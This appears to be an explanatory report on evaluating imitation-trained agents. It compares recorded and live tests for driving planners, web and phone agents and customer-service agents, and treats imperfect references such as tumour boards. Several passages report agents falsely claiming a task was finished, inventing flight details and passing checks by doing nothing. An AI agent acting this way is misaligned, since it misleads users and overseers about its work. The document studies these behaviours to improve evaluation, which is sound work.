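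Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* that an agent can manage without queries by recognising that an unfamiliar state resembles a familiar one, provided its description of the states captures the right similarities. They tested three descriptions in a race between two agents to one corner of a three-by-three grid. With two of them, behavioural cloning fitted the training data perfectly but remained exploitable. With the third, a simple neural network, the Nash gap fell to zero. An evaluator therefore couldn't tell from perfect agreement on the training data which agent had learned to handle unfamiliar states.

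Good descriptions are hard to find in larger games, so Viano and colleagues also developed a method that explores and queries the reference. They compared it with behavioural cloning in Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win and a perfect solver supplied the reference moves. Playing first against an approximate best response, the cloned agent won none of its games and the agent trained with queries won 21%. Against the noisiest version of the solver, the cloned agent won 54% and the agent trained with queries won 97%.

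## Testing on recorded states and on the states the agent reaches

A self-driving car's own errors can take it into situations it hasn't learned to handle, even though other road users rarely look for such weaknesses. A small steering error takes it to a position that the recorded human driver never occupied, and it has to keep driving from there. Open-loop evaluation scores an agent's choices in recorded situations, which its actions don't change, so it never tests those positions. Closed-loop evaluation lets the agent act, usually in a simulator, and scores what follows, including situations that its own errors create.

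### Distance from the recorded path

Open-loop driving tests traditionally use displacement error. From one moment of a recorded drive, the model plans where the car should be at several times over the next few seconds. If *x*(*t*) is the planned position at time *t* and *h*(*t*) is where the human driver actually was, the average displacement error over *n* times is

(1/*n*) Σ ‖*x*(*t*) − *h*(*t*)‖,

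which is the average distance between the two positions.

Suppose that three seconds after the moment in question, the driver passed a parked van with 0.3 metres to spare. Plan A moves into an empty lane on the left. Plan B stays close to the driver's path but drifts towards the van. Both keep the driver's speed, so they differ from the recording only in sideways position.

| Metres from the driver's position | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s | Average |
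|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: safe lane change | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Plan B: near-copy that hits the van | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Plan B's error is less than an eighth of plan A's. Squaring the distances before averaging would make plan A look 78 times worse.

Displacement error also ignores direction. *Making Progress Measurable* (KE:SAI, 2026) points out that changing speed within a lane can produce a larger error than swerving off the road. If the driver in the example was travelling at 10 metres per second, a plan to drive at 9 would fall 1, 2, 3 and then 4 metres behind, for an average error of 2.5 metres, slightly worse than the lane change. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that two plans can also have similar errors even if one brakes and accelerates hard and the other is smooth.

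A better formula can't make up for the limits of the recordings. Most recorded driving is straight and steady, so a model can score well on average by copying the easy stretches precisely, even if it does badly on the rare hard ones, as Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*. The other road users' movements are also fixed, so when a plan merges into a gap, the recording can't show whether the driver behind would have braked.

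Developers of robot arms also test models only on recorded states if they choose between them by validation loss, the error on demonstrations they held back from training. An arm that nudges a cup while reaching for it must then grasp the cup in a position that the demonstrations may not include.

### How well open-loop scores predict driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) compared driving models' prediction errors on recorded data with how well the models drove. Two models with identical errors could differ dramatically in driving performance. They also found that the errors predicted driving performance much better when they chose the test recordings and the error measure carefully.

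Some of that improvement disappeared when *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) retested two of the more successful measures on harder simulated driving. Their correlations with an overall driving score were only 0.22 and 0.56, and both correlated with it less well than the plain displacement error at the end of the planned path. The paper suggests they had looked good earlier because the original driving tests were so simple. Its new measure reached a correlation of 0.69, which leaves more than half of the variation in driving scores unexplained.

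A model that ignores the road can also score well on a weak test. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined models tested on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Models that received the car's own speed relied mostly on that and made little use of their cameras, because most of the scenarios were simple. If a car is travelling at a steady 10 metres per second on a straight road, a model that assumes it will continue that way has no error. Even if the driver starts braking gently, at 0.5 metres per second squared, the model's average error over the next three seconds is only about 1.2 metres, half that of the safe lane change.

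*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) accepts this criticism of nuScenes but argues that open-loop evaluation is still useful. It attributes the problem to the choice of recordings and measures, and points out that open-loop tests are fast enough to guide development. The paper's model improved on earlier ones in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, so the two don't always conflict.

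On nuPlan, however, the open-loop and closed-loop tests ranked planners in opposite orders. nuPlan includes about 1,300 hours of driving and a simulator, so researchers can run both tests on the same planner. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), planners trained on human driving did best in the open-loop test. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule that sets the car's speed from the distance to the car in front, did best in the closed-loop test. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) similarly found that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner in closed loop. A hybrid of rules and learning then won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other entries.

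The reversal may exaggerate how good the rules are. When nuPlan's simulated traffic reacts to the car, it also follows a version of IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* warns that this could give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. The planner will look skilful in this traffic because it expects other cars to follow its own rule, and the simulated cars do.

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the gap between the two kinds of test to what happens after the first plan. A car that plans several seconds ahead usually drives only the start of that path before it receives new images and plans again. An open-loop score grades the whole path, including the part the car will never drive, and ignores whether successive plans fit together. A car might plan to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. Each plan would be safe by itself, but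 the car would keep heading for the obstacle. When Zhao and colleagues tested several planners, the correlation between open- and closed-loop results fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than a single plan.

### Simulating a plan from a recorded moment

*NAVSIM* is a middle ground between open- and closed-loop evaluation. It takes a plan made from one recorded moment and simulates the car following it for four seconds, without replanning, while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the formula for the score:

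NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C)/12.

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC whether the car avoids coming within seconds of a collision, and C comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a high comfort score can't make up for a crash.

This score ranks the earlier plans sensibly. Plan B hits a vehicle, so its NC and total score are both 0. Plan A scores 1 if it makes full progress and passes the other checks. The plan to drive at 9 metres per second scores (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.96, if that speed counts as 90% progress. A plan that made no progress but was safe and comfortable would still score 7/12, or 0.58, so standing still is a useful baseline.

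The best planners now outscore the recorded human drivers. In *DriveZero* (2026), a planner given the exact state of its surroundings instead of camera images scored 95.8 out of 100, and the human driver scored 94.8. The planner was about as safe as the human over the four seconds scored, and its advantage came from progress, where it scored 91.5 to the human's 87.5. These scores don't show that it would drive better than the human over a whole journey.

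Each of these plans starts from a state the human reached. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that NAVSIM's second version keeps this limitation. It adds a second plan, made from images prepared in advance for positions near where the human was four seconds later, so the model never sees a view that its own plan led to.

The self-driving company Waymo allows for safe alternatives in a different way with its Rater Feedback Score. People rate several possible paths for the same recorded moment, and a plan gets credit for being close to a path they rated highly. Guan and colleagues class Waymo's benchmark among those that test rare situations and take human preferences into account. In the van example, raters could approve both the driver's path and the lane change, so plan A would no longer lose points. But plan B might also score well, because it stays within half a metre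 of a good path. The score is reliable only if being near a safe path is safe and raters can tell from a path how the drive would turn out. It also tests only one plan from a state the human reached.

### Cars that can plan a turn but not drive it

To test how models drive in states they reach themselves, Gao and colleagues ran six published driving models on 269 turns at junctions, collected from the simulators HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. These simulators rebuild recorded drives as photorealistic scenes and render new images from wherever the model has taken the car. On NAVSIM's turns, the plans of the four models with NAVSIM scores succeeded 86–95% of the time under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models passed an average of 36% of turns, and the best result on any simulator was 68%. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%.

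Traffic explains little of this. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles that were the model's fault. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it. Most models had difficulty with turns. On Odyssey, four models, including one the researchers trained, passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns.

Gao and colleagues tested a model called garage inside the same junctions from two sets of starting positions. They measured how often it planned to be more than a metre from the human's path two seconds later. This happened in 2–3% of frames when it planned from recorded positions and in 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving. Only the starting positions differed, so an open-loop test, which uses the recorded positions, would have missed most of these bad plans.

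The errors that led to failure could be tiny. The researchers selected turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction. Rotating it in the direction that gave each model trouble made the models fail between a fifth and a third of those turns, while moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. The researchers also corrected the plans in 71 failed turns by the car's heading error relative to the human's path, typically less than 2°. The models then passed 36 of the turns, compared with three when corrections of the same size were made in a random direction.

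Adding artificial errors to a test may not reproduce the ones an agent makes by itself. Gao and colleagues trained a lane-keeping model to turn, first on recorded drives and then, using DAgger, on states it had reached. Its pass rate on AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51% and then to 76%. They then pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the model to steer back. The model recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, while a version trained for just as long without pushes recovered from 14. But it was no better at turns without a push on any of the three simulators. A benchmark built from pushes would have shown a large improvement that didn't carry over to ordinary turns.

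### Rare and dangerous events

Models also do poorly in emergencies that ordinary recordings seldom contain. In *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2024), two well-known planners that did well in ordinary open-loop driving, UniAD and VAD, crashed in 89% and 93% of closed-loop safety runs with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle.

NavSafe-∞, a 2026 benchmark by Yuxin Bao and colleagues, covers a wider range of events. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes it as 280 scenarios in 28 categories, all derived from real drives. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), each event begins with two seconds of recorded driving and then runs until the car succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Gao and colleagues cite its main result, that the best of 20 learned policies handled 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner, and that higher open-loop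 scores didn't reliably lead to better results.

The 19-point difference may not be entirely due to planning. Rule-based planners often receive the exact positions of nearby vehicles, as one does in *DriveZero*'s comparisons, while learned policies must work from images. If that was also true here, some of the learned policies' failures could be due to errors in perception.

Judging plans by their open-loop quality can still help a little. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* added components trained only to make this judgment. The components raised one model's success rate on NavSafe-∞ from 29.4% to 31.1%. On AlpaSim, they helped a second model make more progress and leave the road less often, but it collided slightly more.

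Sometimes the open-loop ranking is wrong. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared ways of creating dangerous scenes for training. For a planner called DiffusionDrive, all three rival methods beat the paper's own on an open-loop test that replayed adversarial traffic. In NeuroNCAP's closed-loop test, the planner crashed in 19.2% of runs after training on the paper's scenes and in 34.3% after training on scenes built from fixed rules. Difficult scenes alone were therefore not enough to make the open-loop test a good guide to closed-loop performance.

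### When closed-loop results mislead

A closed-loop score also depends on how the simulator moves the other cars, which usually either replay a recording or react to the car under test. Replayed cars won't make room or brake for it. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that a model can learn to wait for a gap that is certain to open in the recording, instead of negotiating for one. They therefore trained their model among reactive cars. But they tested it in recorded traffic, because a score among reactive cars would also depend on how realistically those cars behaved.

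Replaying the human drive in the simulator can reveal a misleading score. HUGSIM adds vehicles to 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one of them at the car. Gao and colleagues found that the recorded human drive scores 0.88 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them, because a recording can't react to them. This shows that HUGSIM's overall score depends heavily on reactions to scripted traffic, not that the human drove badly. Two models with the same overall score of 0.46 passed 51% and 68% of turns. On Odyssey, the human replay failed 12 turns by leaving the mapped road by less than 0.8 metres, so the map or a strict tolerance may explain some failures there.

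The controller, which turns a planned path into steering and acceleration, also affects the result. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their own model passed half as many turns. They tried this with only one model, so the size of the effect may not be typical. Still, an evaluator who compares results from two simulators can't assume that the driving model caused the difference.

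A model trained on real camera images can also perform worse on simulated ones. Zhao and colleagues found that such changes in appearance badly damaged planning, but that adjusting how the model processed the images largely repaired it. A failure in an unfamiliar simulator may therefore be caused by the images, in which case it wouldn't occur on a real road.

Developers can tune a model to a simulator as easily as to a set of recordings. Gao and colleagues tested models on three benchmarks. The developers of five of these models, including the team's own, had trained on one of the benchmarks or used it to report results. Those five models passed an average of 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two. An evaluator should therefore include at least one simulator that the developers didn't use.

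Even in closed loop, a planner may score almost as well without cameras as with them. *Driving on Memory* (2026) tested planners without cameras and found that they fell much further behind in closed loop than in open loop, partly because they no longer received the human driver's speed after the first step. But on HUGSIM's nuScenes scenes, a planner without cameras still scored 32.2%, compared with 36.4% for a similar one with cameras. The paper attributes this small gap to scenes that required little interaction with moving traffic.

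## Tasks with several correct routes

Developers must also choose between recorded and live tests for language-model agents that operate websites, phone apps or customer-service software. These agents receive a task in words and carry it out by clicking, typing or making tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as "open this order". The reference is usually a single human demonstration of each task, but most tasks have several correct routes.

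### One refund, four scores

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a faulty kettle, to the card they paid with. The demonstrator made four tool calls:

1. Find the customer's account.
2. Open the order.
3. Open the returns policy.
4. Refund the kettle to the card.

Agent F always reads the policy first, then finds the account, opens the order and makes the refund. Agent G copies the first three calls exactly but then gives the refund as store credit. An evaluator could score them in four ways:

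- Exact-sequence match: the agent passes if it makes the same calls in the same order.
- Unordered match: the agent passes if it makes the same calls in any order.
- Per-step match: the evaluator shows the agent the demonstrator's history up to each step, asks for the next call, and reports the share that match.
- Final-state check: the evaluator ignores the calls and compares the shop's records afterwards with what they should be.

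| | Agent F: different order | Agent G: wrong last step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-sequence match | Fail | Fail |
| Unordered match | Pass | Fail |
| Per-step match | 50% | 75% |
| Final-state check | Pass | Fail |

At each of the first three steps, the history doesn't show the policy being opened, so agent F chooses to open it. This matches the demonstrator only at the third step. F also matches at the last step, so it scores two out of four. Per-step match therefore ranks the agent that got the refund wrong above the one that got it right. Unordered match scores both agents correctly here, but if the demonstrator had found the account by email address, it would fail agent F for using a phone number, while the final-state check would still pass F.

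### What counts as a matching step

*Mind2Web* (2023) introduced a widely used set of over 2,000 recorded web tasks. A step succeeds if the agent picks an acceptable element of the page, such as a button, and performs the right operation on it. A task succeeds only if every step does. An agent with an independent 90% chance of matching each step would succeed on only 48% of seven-step tasks (0.9⁷). Researchers still report this "task success" in 2026, although, as *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) points out, the agent doesn't complete any task in a live browser.

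Small choices in the matching rule can change the score. *ScribeAgent* (2024) accepted not only the reference element but also any element with the same type and text, which raised its agent's task success and element accuracy by an average of 8%. For phone agents, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) supplements the usual bounding-box test with a looser score, which accepts any click no farther from the annotated point than 14% of the screen's width. On a screen seven centimetres wide, that is about a centimetre, so a click on the next button could count as correct.

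The demonstrations can also be wrong. According to *GUI-Libra*, roughly 20% of the action types and click positions in AndroidControl, a popular collection of recorded phone tasks, are incorrect. An agent that did everything right would score only about 80% against these labels.

### Recorded and live websites

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) tested four agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, both against the recordings and on the live websites, where a person judged whether each task succeeded. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

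| Agent | Live | Recorded, no mismatches | Recorded, one mismatch allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9 | 4.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| SeeAct | 37.8 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| SeeAct with human help finding elements | 51.1 | 13.3 | 27.8 |

FLAN-T5-XL is a small language model that the researchers trained on Mind2Web's demonstrations. SeeAct uses a version of GPT-4 that can see the page. The small model beat SeeAct on the recordings but came last on the live sites. When one mismatch was allowed, the recorded test became more misleading, with the small model scoring twice as high as SeeAct. The researchers attribute the reversal to the recordings containing only one of several workable plans. They replaced some tasks that no longer worked, so the recorded and live sets weren't identical. But SeeAct completed three tasks by the recorded standard and 34 live, a difference far too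 large for a few replacements to explain.

Recordings also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference route. They built a successor, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. By human judgment, OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents, all from 2024 or early 2025, completed 28 to 31%.

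Some developers had reported success rates near 90% on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager. WebVoyager also uses live websites, so offline scoring can't explain the difference. Its tasks were easier. A simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample from WebVoyager, compared with 22% from Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues also found that WebVoyager's automatic judge often accepted an agent's false report that it had finished.

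*GUI-Libra* later ran the same agents on a corrected version of Mind2Web and on Online-Mind2Web. Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched 44.9% of the recorded steps, while GPT-4.1, with a second model to locate elements, matched 40.1%. On live sites, Qwen completed only 13.5% of tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 29.7%. These live figures average the scores of two automatic judges, which often disagreed. *GUI-Libra*'s largest model scored 19.3% with one judge and 36.7% with the other, a wider gap than the one between Qwen and GPT-4.1. An evaluator running a live test therefore needs to check the judge's verdicts against people's.

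Live tests are also expensive. A single run cost between $171 and $1,610 for the ten best results on Online-Mind2Web in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Matching recorded steps is much cheaper, so developers have good reason to keep using it if it at least ranks agents correctly.

### Recorded and live phones

The phone benchmark AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 real apps and, as *UI-Mem* (2026) explains, takes its scores directly from the state of the system. Researchers often report it alongside AndroidControl. Here are four agents that *GUI-Libra* tested on both, after correcting AndroidControl's labels:

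| Agent | AndroidControl, steps matched | AndroidWorld, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o with a model to locate elements | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 30.4% |

The recorded test had 398 steps, too few to distinguish these agents, but their live results differ substantially.

*UI-S1* (2025) found that AndroidControl scores explained 47% of the variation in AndroidWorld results (R² = 0.47). AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-S1-7B matched similar shares of recorded steps, 69.2% and 68.2%, but completed 16.4% and 34.0% of live tasks, respectively. The paper also trained one base model in several ways on the same data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded matching the recorded steps raised the step score from 52.7% to 59.0%, but live success rose only from 14.9% to 15.7%. Ordinary supervised training raised the step score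 less, to 56.1%, but live success more, to 21.7%, so choosing between the two by step score would have selected the agent that completed fewer live tasks.

Qu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with six models and found an R² of 0.48. The model with the lowest step score, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, matched 54.5% of recorded steps but completed 52.0% of live tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched 56.7% and completed 13.0%. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is close to the earlier one.

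Part of the problem is that a recorded test gives the agent the demonstrator's history instead of its own. In live use, an agent reads its own earlier reasoning and actions, including any confused ones. *UI-S1* proposes a "semi-online" score, which keeps the agent's own outputs in its history and ends the test at the first mismatch. This score had an R² of 0.93 with live results on AndroidWorld. Qu and colleagues used a version that continues after a mismatch by returning to the demonstrator's history, and it also predicted live results better than ordinary step matching. They present it as an approximation of live tests, not a substitute for them. Both versions still count a valid alternative as a mismatch.

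### Why equal step scores can hide different agents

*GUI-Libra* proves a bound that shows what a step score leaves out. For a task of *H* steps, an agent's chance of success is at least

1 − *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − *V*).

A step score measures *M*, the average probability that the agent takes the demonstrated action in recorded states. *V* is the average probability that it takes some other valid action in those states. *C* is the largest ratio of how often the agent reaches a state to how often that state appears in the recordings.

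The bound assumes that a run fails only if the agent takes an invalid action. On recorded states, the chance of an invalid action is 1 − *M* − *V*. Multiplying by *C* accounts for states the agent reaches more often than the demonstrator did, and multiplying by *H* sums the risk over all steps.

Suppose two agents have the same step score, each matching 80% of steps on five-step tasks, and *C* is 1. If nearly all of the first agent's mismatches are valid actions, so that *V* is 0.18, the bound guarantees it a success rate of at least 90%. If the second agent's mismatches are all mistakes, *V* is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also guarantees nothing if an agent can reach a state that the recordings don't contain.

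Training can keep *C* and *V* from changing much by penalising an agent for moving away from the policy it first learned from demonstrations, as some developers do. Among versions of *GUI-Libra*'s agents saved during training, the correlation between AndroidControl and AndroidWorld scores was 0.89 with this penalty and 0.63 without it. Step matching may therefore be a reasonable way to compare versions of one agent trained with the penalty, even though it compares unrelated agents poorly.

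Another remedy is to record more routes. *AndroidLens* (2025) accepts a step if it matches any of several valid demonstrations. It also reports the average share of a task's milestones that an agent reaches, because almost every agent scored close to zero when only whole tasks counted. Milestones give partial credit without prescribing every click, but *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) points out that they reveal little about what goes wrong between them.

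### How final-state checks fail

*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to read and change the company's database. The benchmark then compares the final database with the one that the reference changes would have produced. Lookups don't change the database, so agents can do them in any order.

This method still depends on a reference solution, because the expected state comes from running one correct sequence of tool calls (*A Matter of TASTE*, 2026). If the kettle's owner would accept either a refund or a replacement, but the reference sequence issues a refund, an agent that sends a replacement fails. *τ-bench*'s designers tried to prevent this by writing instructions that allow only one outcome. However, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found tasks that left out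 legitimate alternatives. In some cases, a check written in ordinary language accepted the alternative while the database comparison rejected it.

Faults in the benchmark's software can also go unnoticed. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes errors that occur both when the reference is created and when the agent's actions are replayed. For example, if a refund tool wrongly leaves out the delivery charge, the expected database and the agent's will contain the same error, so comparing them will show no difference.

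A final-state check can also pass an agent that does nothing, since *τ-bench* includes requests that the rules forbid. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that such an agent passes 38% of airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o. The do-nothing agent passes only 6% of retail tasks. In a few other tasks, the user asks for information and the check searches the agent's reply for the right text, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

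The same audit recommends three precautions for final-state checks. The expected states should include every successful outcome, the check should cover things that ought to stay unchanged, and the required change should be too complicated to happen by accident. The second precaution catches side effects. If agent F refunded the kettle but also cancelled the customer's other order, a check limited to the kettle would still pass the agent.

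Checks on live websites can also fail an agent that succeeded. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, locates some results by their position in a web page's code. Website changes since its release had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks. The audit estimates that this lowered one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

### When the route matters

Sometimes a correct final state isn't enough. *τ-bench*'s shop requires agents to get the customer's confirmation before making certain changes, but the final database looks the same whether or not the agent asked. An evaluator can test this without going back to a fixed sequence, by writing the requirement as a constraint. For the kettle, the rules might be:

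- Result: the card receives the price of the kettle, and no other order changes.
- Required approval: before every refund, the customer has confirmed the amount and the card.
- Forbidden action: the agent never opens another customer's account.

A run passes only if it satisfies all three rules. Agent F can still read the policy at any point. An agent that made the refund first and asked for confirmation afterwards would pass both the final-state check and an unordered match, but would break the second rule.

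A benchmark that checks constraints should also check the result, because an agent that does nothing would satisfy a rule against unapproved refunds. When the correct result is no change, a rule can require the agent to open the booking and give the customer the correct reason for refusing.

Cao and colleagues applied this kind of scoring to *τ-bench*. They multiplied each run's success score, 0 or 1, by six more scores that were 0 if the agent broke a rule and 1 otherwise. The rules covered following company policy, describing that policy correctly, doing what it claimed to have done, reporting data accurately, respecting the customer's wishes and answering the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of each model's successes broke at least one rule. These are the success rates in the shop:

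| Model | Final result only | Result and all six rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Kimi overtakes Mistral when the score counts rule violations. But in the airline tasks, only 24 to 35% of each model's violations were actions that broke company policy. Many of the others were false statements, such as invented flight details. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. The researchers checked all 131 successful airline runs that it had flagged and confirmed about 94%, but this check couldn't reveal violations it had missed. The scoring also treats every violation as equally serious, which the researchers acknowledge is a limitation.

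An evaluator should require a step only if someone could reasonably object to its absence even when the result was right. A customer could object to an unconfirmed refund, but not to an agent that read the policy before opening the order. Slowness can also be a fair objection. Xue and colleagues found that Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones. A limit on time or steps would penalise slowness without requiring the agent to follow a particular sequence of actions.

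## Agents that may be better than their reference

An agent loses points when it takes a different but equally good route from its reference. It can also lose points by being better than its reference. If a clinician chooses the wrong drug in 10% of cases, an agent that always chooses the right one will disagree with the clinician in those cases and score at most 90%.

### How the reference's errors limit the score

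Suppose each situation has two possible actions, one right and one wrong. Let *a* be the agent's accuracy, the share of situations in which it takes the right action, and let *r* be the reference's accuracy. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

The table shows what several agents score against a reference that is right 90% of the time.

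| Agent | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Errors independent of the reference's | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Errors independent of the reference's | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Copies every choice, including the errors | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Copies every error and adds its own in another 5% of cases | 0.85 | 0.95 |

With *k* actions, the agent and the reference can both be wrong and still disagree. If each is equally likely to pick any of the *k* − 1 wrong actions, the formula becomes

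agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)/(*k* − 1).

With five actions, the agent with an accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.856, and the perfect agent still scores 0.90.

This ceiling does little harm by itself. As long as errors are independent and *r* is above 1/*k*, a more accurate agent has a higher expected score. An evaluator who knows *r* can also calculate an agent's accuracy from its score. With two actions, *a* = (agreement + *r* − 1)/(2*r* − 1), so when *r* is 0.9, a score of 0.86 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.95.

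Shared errors cause the problem, and they are likely when developers trained the agent on the reference's choices or when both lack the same information. If both are wrong in a fraction *s* of situations, the two-action formula becomes *a* + *r* − 1 + 2*s*. A score of 0.90 against this reference is then consistent with any agent accuracy from 0.80 to 1. A score above 0.90 proves that the agent shares some of the reference's errors, because the two can't both be right more often than the reference is.

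### Lessons from diagnostic tests

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an existing one, which they call the reference standard. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) points out that no single error-free test exists for most conditions.

Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and the reference standard correctly classifies 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. It labels 180 people as sick, 90 of them wrongly. A perfect new test would be negative for those 90, so it would appear to miss half of all cases, even though it agrees with the reference on 900 of the 1,000 people. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* warns that ignoring the reference's errors can make a new test look either worse or better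 than it is.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating tests without a complete, error-free reference. The simplest remedy is to correct the result algebraically, much like working backwards from 0.86 to 0.95. This requires a good estimate of the reference's accuracy from another study, and the standard formulas also require the test's errors to be independent of the reference's.

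Another remedy is to have a panel of experts decide each case from all the available evidence, sometimes including the patient's later outcome. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that "strong personalities" can dominate these meetings and that experts who know the new test's result may be influenced by it. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) write in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* that forcing a panel to give a yes-or-no verdict on an uncertain case can also bias the results.

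Latent-class models treat the right answer as unknown and estimate everyone's accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose an agent agrees with each of two doctors 86% of the time, and the doctors agree with each other 82% of the time. With two actions and independent errors, 2 × agreement − 1 equals (2*a* − 1)(2*r* − 1) for any pair. The agent's accuracy therefore satisfies

(2*a* − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.72/0.64 = 0.81,

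so *a* is 0.95, and each doctor's accuracy comes out at 0.90. Nobody had to know a single right answer.

But suppose the doctors trained together and share half of their errors. Their accuracies are unchanged, but they now agree with each other 90% of the time. The same calculation gives the agent an accuracy of 0.90 and the doctors 0.95, which reverses their true order. More elaborate models allow for shared errors, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that models with different assumptions about those errors can fit the data equally well and still give different accuracy estimates. Latent-class models also assume that all the tests measure the same condition, as *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* explains. An agent that aims only at survival and a doctor who also considers the patient's comfort would violate that assumption.

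### Watson and the cancer specialists

Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Hospitals evaluated it mainly by comparing its advice with the decisions of their own tumour boards. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine such studies, with 2,463 patients in total. In 52.7% of cases, the boards chose a treatment that Watson had labelled "recommended". When "for consideration" also counted as a match, agreement was 81.5% across the eight studies with suitable data.

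Seven studies gave a full breakdown of 1,738 cases. In 166 of them the board chose a treatment that Watson advised against, and in 110 it chose one that Watson didn't offer. Those 276 cases could be Watson's errors, the boards' errors, or reasonable differences in practice, and the agreement rate can't separate them.

Agreement also depended on the kind of treatment. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a breast cancer study in which Watson agreed with 99.6% of hormone treatments after surgery but only 7% of those for advanced disease.

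In a smaller study of breast cancer, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three experts reviewed the records of up to 88 patients without seeing Watson's advice. The expert who had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose Watson's recommended option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. The difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.1), but we would expect it if Watson had learned that hospital's preferences. Watson's recommendations also matched the experts' choices more often (78.5%) than the treatments the patients had actually received (69.3%), so its score depends on which doctors supply the reference.

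### Judging a treatment policy by what happened to patients

Patients' outcomes don't directly show who was right, because a medical record contains only what happened after the treatment the patient received, not what would have happened after the one the agent preferred. Estimating a policy's results from records of someone else's decisions is called off-policy evaluation.

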